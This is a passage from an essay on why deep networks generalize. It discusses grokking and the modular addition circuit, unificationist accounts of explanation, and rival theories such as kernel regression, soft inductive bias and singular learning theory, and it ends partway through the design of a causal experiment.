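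The earlier ablations could not have settled this, because both algorithms use the same waves and removing a key frequency should harm either one. An ablation can show that a part matters without showing how the network combines it with other parts. The two networks also differ, even though the same disc was found in both. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the correct answer's score varies independently of the distance between the inputs, and the networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

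A more abstract description may cover both. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. On their account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the correct one. They calculated that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and observed this growth in both types of transformer and in fully connected networks.

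Whether the networks share one algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. The abstract description is enough to explain why many different networks add correctly, but predicting that a particular network will have trouble with opposite numbers requires the details of the Pizza algorithm.

### How the network works and how it arose

The trigonometric identities hold for every a and b, including pairs that were not in the training set, which explains why the network is right about unseen pairs. This explanation does more than restate the network's low error, because it describes the steps that produce each answer and lets us predict what would happen if someone removed a frequency.

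A lookup table of the training pairs would have fitted the training data just as well, so describing the circuit does not explain why training ended with the circuit rather than the table. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reverse question of what a trained network computes from the forward question of why training should produce such a network from the data.

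The original puzzle about interpolators is mostly about why training so reliably finds networks that generalize. Even a complete account of how one network classifies photographs would leave that question open.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer to the forward question. Training with weight decay minimizes

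loss on the training data + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally high scores with smaller weights. On their theory, the network memorizes first because memorizing is faster to learn. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, training can then lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the memorized solution.

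The theory also predicts when this should happen. A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, while a generalizing circuit already handles new examples correctly. Suppose that, for a given score, memorizing adds 0.5 to the sum of squared weights per example, while the generalizing circuit needs 1,000 in total. Memorizing then has the smaller sum below a critical size of 2,000 examples and the larger sum above it.

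Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Memorizing takes larger weights as the training set grows, but generalizing does not | Confirmed, using networks trained on random labels as the memorizers |
| A network that generalizes will go back to memorizing if training continues on too few examples ("ungrokking") | Confirmed, with a sharp change at a certain training set size |
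| Accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Confirmed, with nearly identical curves |
| Near the critical size, some networks will generalize only partly ("semi-grokking") | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs |

The ungrokking experiment is good causal evidence. The researchers changed the size of the training set in networks that already contained the generalizing circuit, and accuracy collapsed at about the size where the theory predicts that memorizing starts to require smaller weights than generalizing. Stronger weight decay might have been expected to protect the circuit, so its failure to do so is also informative. Semi-grokking is weaker support because it is consistent with the theory but does not strictly follow from it.

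The theory doesn't explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, which Varma and colleagues leave open.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main difficulty for the theory is that some networks grok without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without it while its weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found the same for modular addition and subtraction. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' transformers never generalized without some form of regularization, and in Harwani's experiments weight decay led to generalization but seeking flatness alone did not.

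The exceptions refute the claim that grokking requires weight decay or a falling norm, but not the claim about efficiency, which concerns the scores a circuit produces relative to its weights. If the norm doubles while the scores become ten times as high, the network has become more efficient. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias also favours efficient circuits. Testing this would require measuring efficiency in networks trained without weight decay.

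*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, with the strongest weight decay mentioned, networks generalized at a weight norm of about 49 whether training was fast or slow. With weaker weight decay the norm was 55 or 63, and it also rose with the modulus. The paper treats this pattern as observational and uses a separate test to argue that the norm plays a causal role. Since the norm at which networks generalize depends on the training setup, small weights cannot be the whole explanation.

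### Why training produces waves

Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the data. In modular addition, increasing b by 1 shifts the correct answer by 1. A wave keeps its shape when shifted, so the equations for training separate into one set for each frequency. Consider a single neuron, and let u, v and z be the strengths of one wave in its weights from a, from b and to the output. Leaving out the phases, u changes at about the rate

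C × v × z − λ × u

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The equations for v and z have the same form. Suppose C is 1 and λ is 0.1. If all three strengths start at 0.2, each grows at a rate of 0.02. If they start at 0.05, each shrinks at a rate of 0.0025. Weight decay therefore eliminates weak waves, while strong ones reinforce themselves.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove a related result about how frequencies compete within a neuron. The frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and eventually dominates, so the random starting weights help determine which frequencies a network uses. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the number of neurons the circuit is spread over depends on the learning rule but varies little between random starts.

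Wang and colleagues derive the waves by assuming small starting weights and a training set that contains every pair. Because this leaves no unseen pairs, the derivation explains why waves form but not why the network learns them instead of a lookup table. To cover incomplete data, they estimate the error from missing pairs and wrong labels, and show that it averages to zero.

They also trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks fitted all the training labels and got no unseen pairs right. With moderate weight decay, they generalized and did not fit the random labels. With weaker weight decay, they fitted nearly all the random labels and still got nearly all unseen pairs right. A network can therefore contain a generalizing circuit and memorized exceptions at the same time.

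### Turning circuits into proofs

An accurate description of a circuit should help to prove how well the network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The circuit gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

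There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and needs no understanding of the circuit. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the others. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the circuit description and assume the worst case for whatever the description leaves out.

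| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses how attention increases with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies two of the network's components | 2 million | 61.0% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding but gave weaker guarantees. Short proofs of the same kind gave stronger guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. This gives a way to grade a circuit description, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for judging both accuracy and simplicity.

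The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee but reveals nothing about how the network works. A short proof that gives a good guarantee indicates understanding. Even then, the proof is about the trained network and does not explain why training produced it.

Small unexplained parts are a serious obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified several components separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

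### Incomplete circuits and larger models

Even the modular addition circuit is not fully explained. Nanda and colleagues' formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79. Zhong and colleagues ran one layer of the Pizza network on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later analyzed that step as a form of numerical integration.

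Finding a circuit may also not explain why some models generalize and others don't. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that have to combine facts and found that they followed the same reasoning paths before and after grokking. Because the paths don't differ, by Lipton's difference condition they cannot explain why only the grokked models generalize. The paper proposes that grokking brings memorized facts into a circuit that already exists. It also describes "fake grokking", in which accuracy rises without the circuit forming.

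Language models are much harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort to analyse a one-layer network trained on a single task, and in November 2026 "Understanding AI from the Inside" still described grokking as the setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely. Checking every possible input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. There is also no formula for the correct next word, so researchers would first have to specify what a proof should guarantee. The theory of circuit efficiency is also harder to apply to language models, because Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, rather than one clear group that memorizes and another that generalizes.

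### Do readable parts explain generalization?

Batterman and Woodward doubt that making networks understandable would automatically explain why they generalize. The features that networks use might explain their success even if they are too complicated to translate into human categories. Batterman and Woodward are also interested in what networks have in common rather than in one network's decisions. Simon and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare interpretability to biology and the theory of training to physics.

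The objection is convincing against methods that only highlight which parts of an image influenced a decision, which are among Batterman and Woodward's examples, but it is weaker against circuits. The modular addition circuit explains correct answers on unseen inputs because of what its parts do, and the explanation would hold even if nobody could understand the circuit. A circuit can also be a general feature if many networks learn it, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue from hundreds of circuits. Wang and colleagues' derivation supports Batterman and Woodward's main thesis, because it traces the circuit to the structure of the data.

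To extend this reply to photographs, researchers would have to find circuits that many image networks share and show that generalization depends on them. They could test this by disabling such a circuit in networks that have also memorized some wrongly labelled images. If generalization depends on the circuit, accuracy on new images should collapse while the network still gives the memorized wrong labels.

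## Unification as a test of rival theories

The modular addition circuit explains how certain networks succeed at one task. Some theorists hope to explain much more by deriving most of the puzzling behaviour of deep networks from a few principles. According to the unificationist account, explaining consists of deriving many phenomena from few principles in this way. The account offers a way to compare broad theories of generalization, but a theory can look unified merely because it fits every possible result.

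### Explaining more with fewer patterns

The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counts argument patterns instead. An argument pattern consists of a template with blanks, instructions for filling them in, and a record of which steps follow from which.

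Gregor Mendel's work on peas provides an example. A plant has two copies of a gene, passes each on with probability ½, and shows the recessive trait only if both copies are recessive. If both parents have one dominant and one recessive copy, a quarter of their offspring should show the recessive trait. The same template works for seed colour and seed shape, and it would be wrong if half the offspring of a large cross of this kind showed the recessive trait.

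For Kitcher, a set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent ones, meaning their conditions are harder to satisfy. These aims can conflict. For example, when geneticists found that some genes tend to be inherited together, they added a blank to their pattern for the probability that this happens. The new pattern covered more cases but ruled out less.

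Kitcher also forbids applying a pattern of derivation selectively. Anyone who accepts a derivation of Mars's orbit has to accept the same derivation for Venus. Likewise, a theorist who derives a network's good performance on photographs from a preference for simple functions has to accept what the same argument implies for tabular data.

### Spurious unification

Without stringency, unification is trivial. The pattern "P, therefore P" yields every known fact, and it is only one pattern. Kitcher excludes it because all the content comes from whatever fills the blank. A similar pattern is easy to construct for machine learning:

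1. The network has inductive bias B.
2. B suits dataset D.
3. Therefore the network generalizes on D.

If the network fails to generalize, we can replace "suits" with "does not suit". As long as we use the test error to decide whether B suits D, the pattern fits any result. The pattern becomes stringent only if we specify B in advance and measure how well it suits D without using the test error.

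### What a theory should cover

A reasonable test of rival theories is how well each explains five phenomena: networks' ability to fit noise yet generalize from real data, double descent, the gains from making a network larger, grokking, and scaling laws. In scaling laws, test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation.

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. A 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern well known. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training set. Wilson traces double descent to work from 1989 and notes that the 2019 paper also reported it in random forests, which combine many decision trees.

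The shape of the double descent curve depends partly on how one measures model size. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a criticism that, for several methods other than deep learning, the curve returns to the classical U shape if one counts effective parameters. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also mentions later work that found curves with any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learner's bias. A good derivation should therefore specify when the peak appears.

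### Deriving test error in kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the training labels, using a function called a kernel to measure how similar two inputs are. It matters for deep learning because some very wide networks barely change their weights during training. If such a network learns by gradient descent with small steps on squared error, its training reduces to kernel regression.

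Mathematicians can break a kernel down into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. Let vᵢ be the strength of pattern i in the function to be learned, n the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the label noise. If the model fits its training data perfectly, one can predict its test error as follows:

1. Find the number κ for which the sum of λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) over all patterns equals n.
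2. Calculate the share of each pattern that the model learns, Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ).
3. Calculate

   test error = n / (n − sum of Lᵢ²) × (sum of (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²)

If there are fewer patterns than examples, κ is 0 and every Lᵢ is 1. The derivation treats the patterns' values on random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers. This is only approximately true of real data, but Simon and colleagues report that such predictions are accurate.

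Now take a linear model of the kind Wilson uses to show double descent. The label is a random number with variance 1, and each of p features equals the label plus its own noise, also with variance 1. One pattern is the average of the features, with eigenvalue p + 1. The other p − 1 patterns are differences between features, with eigenvalue 1, and they are useless for prediction. Even the best linear predictor has an error of 1/(p + 1), which acts like label noise. With 100 training examples, the formula gives:

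| Features | Approximate test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 0.11 |
| 110 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 |

The error peaks between 90 and 110 features, where the model can barely fit the training data and relies heavily on the useless differences. With 200 features, κ is about 1.01. The model learns 99.5% of the average but only about half of each difference, so the multiplier in step 3 falls to about 2. The remaining error is 1/201, and doubling it gives 0.010.

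The same formula also applies when a model fits noise. If the labels have extra noise with variance 0.1, a model with 1,000 features fits every noisy training label and has an error of about 0.113 on new noisy labels, of which 0.1 is unavoidable. A model with 110 features also fits every training label, but its error is about 1.2.

It can also produce a scaling law. Suppose the eigenvalues follow a power law and vᵢ² falls as 1/i^1.5. With n training examples, the model learns roughly the first n patterns, and the error from the rest is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves the error.

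The formula also limits what a kernel can learn. The shares Lᵢ can never add up to more than n, so a kernel can learn one pattern better only by learning others worse. In the task Wen and colleagues used to study sharpness-aware minimization, the label is the product of the first two of 30 numbers, and there are 435 possible pairs. A kernel that treats all the inputs alike can learn at most 100/435, or 23%, of the correct pattern from 100 examples. That leaves a squared error of at least 0.59, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Some of Wen and colleagues' networks generalized from 100 examples, so they were not behaving like kernel regression. The derivation thus makes predictions that can be wrong, and they are wrong for networks that learn new features. It also leaves out grokking, because it gives only the final error.

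### Wilson's soft inductive bias

Wilson presents soft inductive bias, the preference for simple functions among those that fit the data, as a unifying principle. It accounts for how models can fit noise, because a flexible model can fit random labels but will fit real labels with a simpler function.

For double descent and gains from size, Wilson adds the premise that larger networks prefer simple functions more strongly. He measures this by effective dimensionality,

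sum of hᵢ / (hᵢ + α)

where the h's are eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a constant. Directions in which the loss curves sharply count as about 1, and flat ones count as about 0. As ResNet-18s trained on 100 classes of photographs grew wider, this number rose until they could fit the training set and then fell, and so did test loss.

Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks have the stronger preference. In Friedman's terms, this is one more fact we have to accept without explanation. Effective dimensionality also measures flatness, and the flattest networks in Harwani's experiments memorized.

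Wilson says his bounds are consistent with scaling laws and that other researchers have found both scaling laws and grokking in linear models, but he does not try to derive either. Consistency is weaker than derivation because a bound allows any error below it. His bounds show that a high true error is very unlikely in a network that fits its training data well and compresses to a very small size, but they rule out little else.

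Wilson makes a riskier claim, that good solutions outnumber bad ones so heavily that an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find a bad one. But Harwani's networks memorized the training data when trained on modular addition without weight decay. Wilson could reply that good solutions are not so numerous on that task. To avoid spurious unification, he would then need a way to tell in advance which tasks have mostly good solutions.

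### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory modelled on branches of physics is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence: simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories that separate out the effects of training settings, and behaviour that many different systems share.

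They set seven goals for the theory. It should be fundamental (starting from the equations of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it stops applying).

Some of its results are very stringent. Suppose the loss in some direction is ½hx², where h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so the magnitude of x grows with every step if h is greater than 2/η. With a step size of 0.02, the limit is 100. In experiments with three architectures, sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) rose to about 2/η during full-batch training and stayed near that value. A network that trained steadily with sharpness ten times the limit would be hard to reconcile with this account. But the result is about training, and Simon and colleagues say it is an open problem why lower curvature sometimes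 improves generalization.

Learning mechanics does not yet derive the five phenomena from one set of assumptions. Kernel regression covers four of them, at least in simplified settings. Theorists use other models for grokking, including one in which a network first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones later. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unified framework for networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs. They consider predicting the exponents of real scaling laws in advance a decisive test, and no theory can do this reliably.

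They also propose the Discretization Hypothesis, a broad principle that real networks approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size usually makes performance worse. They say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. The requirement that nothing else could provide the benefit makes the hypothesis hard to refute. For example, larger language models can overfit sooner on repeated text, but stopping their training earlier might remove that disadvantage.

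### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, relates generalization to the shape of the set of best weights. It asks how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the minimum. If the allowed excess loss is ε, then apart from logarithmic factors,

volume ∝ ε^λ

where λ, the learning coefficient, is unrelated to the eigenvalues above. Suppose a model has two weights and the excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The nearly optimal weights fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the model instead predicts w₁ × w₂ × x and the correct prediction is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)². The best weights then form a cross, because either weight can be zero while the other varies. The nearly optimal area shrinks only about as fast as √ε, so λ is ½.

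A Bayesian learner averages predictions over all possible weight settings, giving more influence to those that explain the data better. Its expected excess loss on new cases is approximately λ/n. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be far smaller. This explains why a network with many weights need not overfit, but not why adding weights often helps.

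The theory also predicts abrupt changes. A Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 100. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the first region until there are about 17,600 examples, then shifts to the second. This resembles grokking, but the shift comes from adding data, while grokking occurs with more training on the same data. Deriving grokking requires a further assumption about how gradient descent relates to Bayesian learning.

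The λ/n formula rules out many possible results because it requires excess loss to fall in proportion to 1/n. However, it holds only as the data grow without limit while the model stays the same size, so it does not cover the interpolation threshold, and a defender of the formula can attribute a slower decline to too little data.

| Theory | Phenomena derived | Main assumptions added | Outcomes ruled out |
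|---|---|---|---|
| Soft inductive bias | Fitting noise yet generalizing; double descent and gains from size in outline | Larger networks prefer simple functions more strongly; real data suit that preference | High error in a network that fits well and compresses to a very small size |
| Learning mechanics | All but grokking in kernel regression; grokking in separate models | Different simplifications for different models | Precise values in simplified settings; few outcomes for networks in general |
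| Singular learning theory | Little overfitting despite many weights; abrupt changes as data grow | Bayesian learning, a fixed model and very large amounts of data | Any rate other than 1/n in the limit |

None of these theories derives all five phenomena for ordinary deep networks. Learning mechanics does best on stringency, because researchers have tested its predictions closely enough to find where they fail. Wilson's account has the widest reach for a single idea, but much of that reach depends on premises it does not derive.

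### Unifying is not the same as finding causes

A single formula can cover different causes. A Gaussian process with a given kernel makes the same average predictions as a network whose training reduces to kernel regression with that kernel and starts from an output of zero, so the same test error formula applies to both. The preference for some functions comes from a prior chosen by the researcher in the Gaussian process, and from the architecture, starting weights and gradient descent in the network. Changing the starting weights can change the network's predictions, but the Gaussian process has no starting weights.

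Kitcher would reply that we learn what depends on what from our most unified picture of the world. On his view, we judge that a tower's height causes the length of its shadow because derivations of the shadow's length from the tower's height belong to the more unified system. He also points out that a complete causal history does not show which of its parts matter. Every encounter between helium and another substance has such a history, but we need a general theory of chemical bonds to identify helium's full outer electron shell as the reason they do not react.

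The helium example is a good argument for using unified theories to decide what to test. A complete record of a training run contains every weight at every step, so we need a theory to decide where to look. But Kitcher's view of causation is less convincing here, because researchers can intervene on training directly. Even if a theory were highly unified, we should reject its claim that gradient descent causes good generalization if replacing gradient descent made no difference.

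Generalization may also have different causes in different domains. Weight decay made the difference between generalizing and not in Harwani's arithmetic experiments, but convolutional networks trained without it still generalize fairly well on photographs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the same phenomenon in deep learning may have several incompatible idealizations.

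Unificationists can accept this. Kitcher observes that two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because they evolved it separately, and that biologists use a different argument pattern for each case. A theory of generalization could likewise contain several argument patterns, as long as it specified when each applies.

"Simplicity" may also unify the phenomena only in name, a worry in line with Sterkenburg and colleagues' criticism of the word. Wilson's polynomial is biased toward low powers of x, a Gaussian process may be biased toward smooth functions, and the bounds for networks use compressed size. If a theorist can fill the blank for "simple" with a different property each time, the pattern is not stringent in Kitcher's sense. Wilson can answer that description length applies to all these models, but to unify them he would have to use the same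 way of encoding functions throughout. Simon and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether deep networks minimize any single kind of complexity.

### Showing which details do not matter

Batterman offers a different way to defend general theories. In his earlier work on physics, he argued that we explain behaviour shared by very different systems by showing which of their details do not matter. In fluids as different as neon and methane, for example, the difference in density between liquid and vapour disappears in almost the same way near the critical temperature, roughly as

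(critical temperature − temperature)^0.33

Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small regions. The differences between molecules matter less with each round of averaging, while features such as the number of spatial dimensions still matter.

This fits well with Woodward's account, because showing that a detail is irrelevant means answering a what-if question with "nothing would change". It also partly answers the objection about different causes, because systems that differ in many ways may still share the few features that matter.

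The kernel regression formula gives an explanation of this kind. The error it predicts depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues, how strongly each pattern appears in the target, the noise and the number of training examples. Two architectures for which these are the same should generalize equally well, whatever their other differences.

For ordinary deep networks, the evidence is mostly observational. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also caution that the measure used to compare two networks' internal activity can affect how similar it appears. A seemingly minor detail can also matter a great deal. If theorists scale the final layer's weights in proportion to 1/√width, an infinitely wide network keeps its initial features, but if they use 1/width, it learns new ones. Batterman's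 kind of explanation would require deriving which details are irrelevant in networks that learn features, and so far theorists have done this only in simplified cases.

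## Interventions that could decide between explanations

Experimenters can change one factor in a network and measure the error even without a unified theory. This decides between two explanations only if they predict different results. The table gives each explanation's prediction for the test error of a network that fits its training data. In the table, replacing the optimizer means picking at random from the weight settings that fit that data.

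| Candidate | Change sharpness, keep the function | Replace the optimizer, keep the architecture | Weaken the simplicity prior, keep the optimizer | Remove one regularity from the data, keep everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | No change | Error rises | Little change | Error rises if the functions SGD favours relied on that regularity |
| Flatness | Error changes if a finished network's sharpness matters; no change if flatness only guides training | Error rises if the new solutions are sharper | Little change if solutions stay equally flat | Little change if solutions stay equally flat |
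| Simplicity prior | No change | Little change | Error rises on simple targets | Error rises if the target becomes less simple |
| Data structure | No change | Either result | Error rises if the old prior suited the data better | Error rises |

Changing a trained network's sharpness without changing the function it computes tests only the claim that sharpness itself affects the network's error. The rescaling argument has already refuted that claim. Proponents of other explanations expect no change in error, because the function determines the error.

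Replacing the optimizer separates implicit bias from the simplicity prior, but not from flatness if the new solutions are also sharper. Johannsen's comparison of batch sizes has this problem, since larger batches raised both sharpness and error. Weakening the prior cannot separate the simplicity prior from data structure, because a prior helps only if it suits the data. Three of the four candidate explanations can predict that error will increase when a regularity is removed from the data, so an increase shows that the regularity matters but not which bias led the network to use it.

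The predictions also assume that each candidate acts alone. If several causes are at work, even a clean intervention can mislead.

### No fixed share of the credit

The accuracies in this table are invented. A matched learner is one whose bias suits the structured data.

| | Structured data | Scrambled data |
|---|---|---|
| Matched learner | 95% | 50% |
| Unmatched learner | 55% | 50% |

Switching to the matched learner adds 40 points on structured data and nothing on scrambled data. So when we go from the unmatched learner on scrambled data (50%) to the matched learner on structured data (95%), how the 45-point gain divides between the two changes depends on their order. If we change the data first, that adds 5 points and changing the learner adds the other 40. If we change the learner first, that adds nothing and changing the data adds all 45.

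The geneticist Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprint of a 1974 article). We can compare two bricklayers' contributions by counting the bricks each one lays, but if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick.

Researchers often divide the variation in their results among the factors instead. If they run each of the four invented combinations equally often, the learner accounts for 28% of the variance in accuracy, the data for 44% and their interaction for the rest. If 90% of the runs use structured data, the learner's share rises to 78%, even though the accuracies in the table have not changed. Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Here, using only structured data raises the variance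 from 356 to 400.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses thousands of experiments that AI agents ran on detecting vehicle collisions. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in performance, but only 50% in a sample with ten experiments from each architecture. Both figures are correct, but they depend on the mix of experiments, so neither measures how important architecture is in general.

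Shares are stable only if effects add up, as when the matched learner gains 40 points on both kinds of data. Otherwise, Lewontin recommends reporting the outcome for every combination, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. One study of fruit flies plotted larval survival against temperature for each genotype. Many of the curves crossed, and no genotype survived best at every temperature.

The generalization experiments show similar interactions. The harm from weakening the prior depended on the target's complexity. The gap between random sampling and gradient descent depended on width and depth in Alexander and colleagues' simplified networks, and on the amount of data in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

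### Backup causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, so the second doesn't fire. The first assassin caused the death, even though the dictator would have died anyway.

A network could generalize just as well after someone replaces SGD with random sampling, even if SGD's bias produced the good solution in the original run. The prior may have taken over only after the replacement. Suppose the error is 5% normally, 5% without SGD's bias, 5% with a weak prior, and 50% with both changes. Testing one factor at a time would show no effect for either.

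*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same problem inside trained networks. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another part. Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of parts, and switching parts on as well as off. Mueller also notes that causes in networks usually add to one another, so removing one often has some measurable effect.

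Removing both factors would show that either is enough, but not which one was at work in the original run. The philosopher David Lewis handled the example of the two assassins by looking at the events between the shot and the death. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air and the second assassin has held fire, the death depends on that bullet, and no similar chain of events leads from the second assassin to the death. In training, we can look at which functions the network learns. If SGD and random sampling have the same error but find different functions, SGD's bias was affecting the outcome even though removing it did not raise the error.

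This matters most for explaining a particular run, whereas a theory about a kind of network mainly has to predict what would happen under each combination.

### Intermediate causes

Some of the candidate explanations may describe steps in a single process. For example, SGD's bias might lower error by leading to flat solutions. Pakman and colleagues regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the simplicity prior rather than a competing explanation.

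Controlling for the later step then hides part of the earlier cause. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, gives an example with numbers. A cause has a direct effect of 0.35 on an outcome. It also has an effect of 0.2 on an intermediate variable, which has an effect of 0.65 on the outcome:

total effect = 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48

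An analysis that controls for the intermediate variable finds only 0.35. If SGD worked entirely through flatness, comparing equally flat networks would make SGD look irrelevant to generalization.

Controlling for a variable can also appear to create an effect that does not exist, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. Suppose that small batches make solutions flatter but do not affect the error, and that learning a simpler function makes a solution both flatter and more accurate. If a large-batch network is as flat as a small-batch one, it has probably learned a simpler function. Large batches would therefore appear to reduce error among equally flat networks.

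A better approach is to change the earlier cause while holding the intermediate one fixed. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) gives the example of COVID-19, where intervening on inflammation provided strong evidence that inflammation was one of the ways the infection killed people, not just a sign of severe illness.

For the simplicity prior, the intermediate variable is the complexity of the learned function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues limited this complexity by discarding every solution above a chosen level in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity barely affected the error with the usual prior, but steadily increased it for a learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit. However, the usual and weakened priors could not be compared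 at equal complexity, because in 10,000 samples all the solutions from the usual prior had complexities below about 70 and all those from the weakened prior were above it.

### Crossing, doses and matched pairs

A fully crossed design tests every combination of factor settings, so four factors with two settings each require 16 combinations. It shows interactions directly, and it reveals backup causes because some networks lack both the main cause and its backup. Harwani's experiments crossed two factors, weight decay and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM sped up generalization when combined with weight decay but could not produce it alone, so testing SAM in only one of those conditions would have missed one of the two effects.

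Varying the strength of a factor provides more information than switching it on and off. Harwani used nine SAM radii from 0.01 to 1.25. With weight decay, the speed-up tended to grow with the radius until about the point where larger radii stopped making solutions flatter, and then shrink. We would expect this pattern if flatness causes the speed-up. But SAM relies on an approximation that fails at large radii, and that failure could also disrupt any other effects SAM has.

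Matching means comparing networks that differ in only one respect, which is difficult to ensure. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing part of a model's attention changed how much it benefited from one treatment of the training data over another. Both versions used the same random seed, but the program drew random numbers in a different order for each, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights they shared started with different values. After the researchers copied the shared weights from one version to the other, the estimated interaction went from −0.69 to +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The experiment therefore no longer showed that removing attention changed the benefit, although the smaller model still performed worse overall.

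Networks should also be compared at the same stage of training. Zhang and Louis recommend comparing them when their predictions have reached the same point, such as when each network first fits all its training data. Otherwise, one network may look flatter only because it trained for longer and became more confident.

Researchers should also specify their predictions in advance, including how they will measure sharpness or simplicity. With dozens of measures available, one will probably fit any result. Mingard and colleagues came close to this standard by using only random networks and the data to calculate what SGD should learn.

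### A feasible experiment

The following experiment applies these designs to Mingard and colleagues' task with seven 0-or-1 inputs, using the same ten-layer tanh networks.

The researchers would vary three things:

1. **Data.** Under the majority rule, the label is 1 if at least two of the first three inputs are 1. Under the parity rule, it is 1 if an odd number of them are. Both rules use the same three inputs and give each label to 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Under majority, each of the three inputs matches the label 75% of the time. Under parity, no single input says anything about it.
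2. **Prior.** The standard deviation σ of the random weights is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Higher values weaken the preference for simple functions.
3. **Method.** The networks come from guess and check, full-batch gradient descent, or gradient descent with SAM at a radius of 0.1% or 1% of the weight norm. Two control methods replace SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length, which seeks flatness far more weakly.

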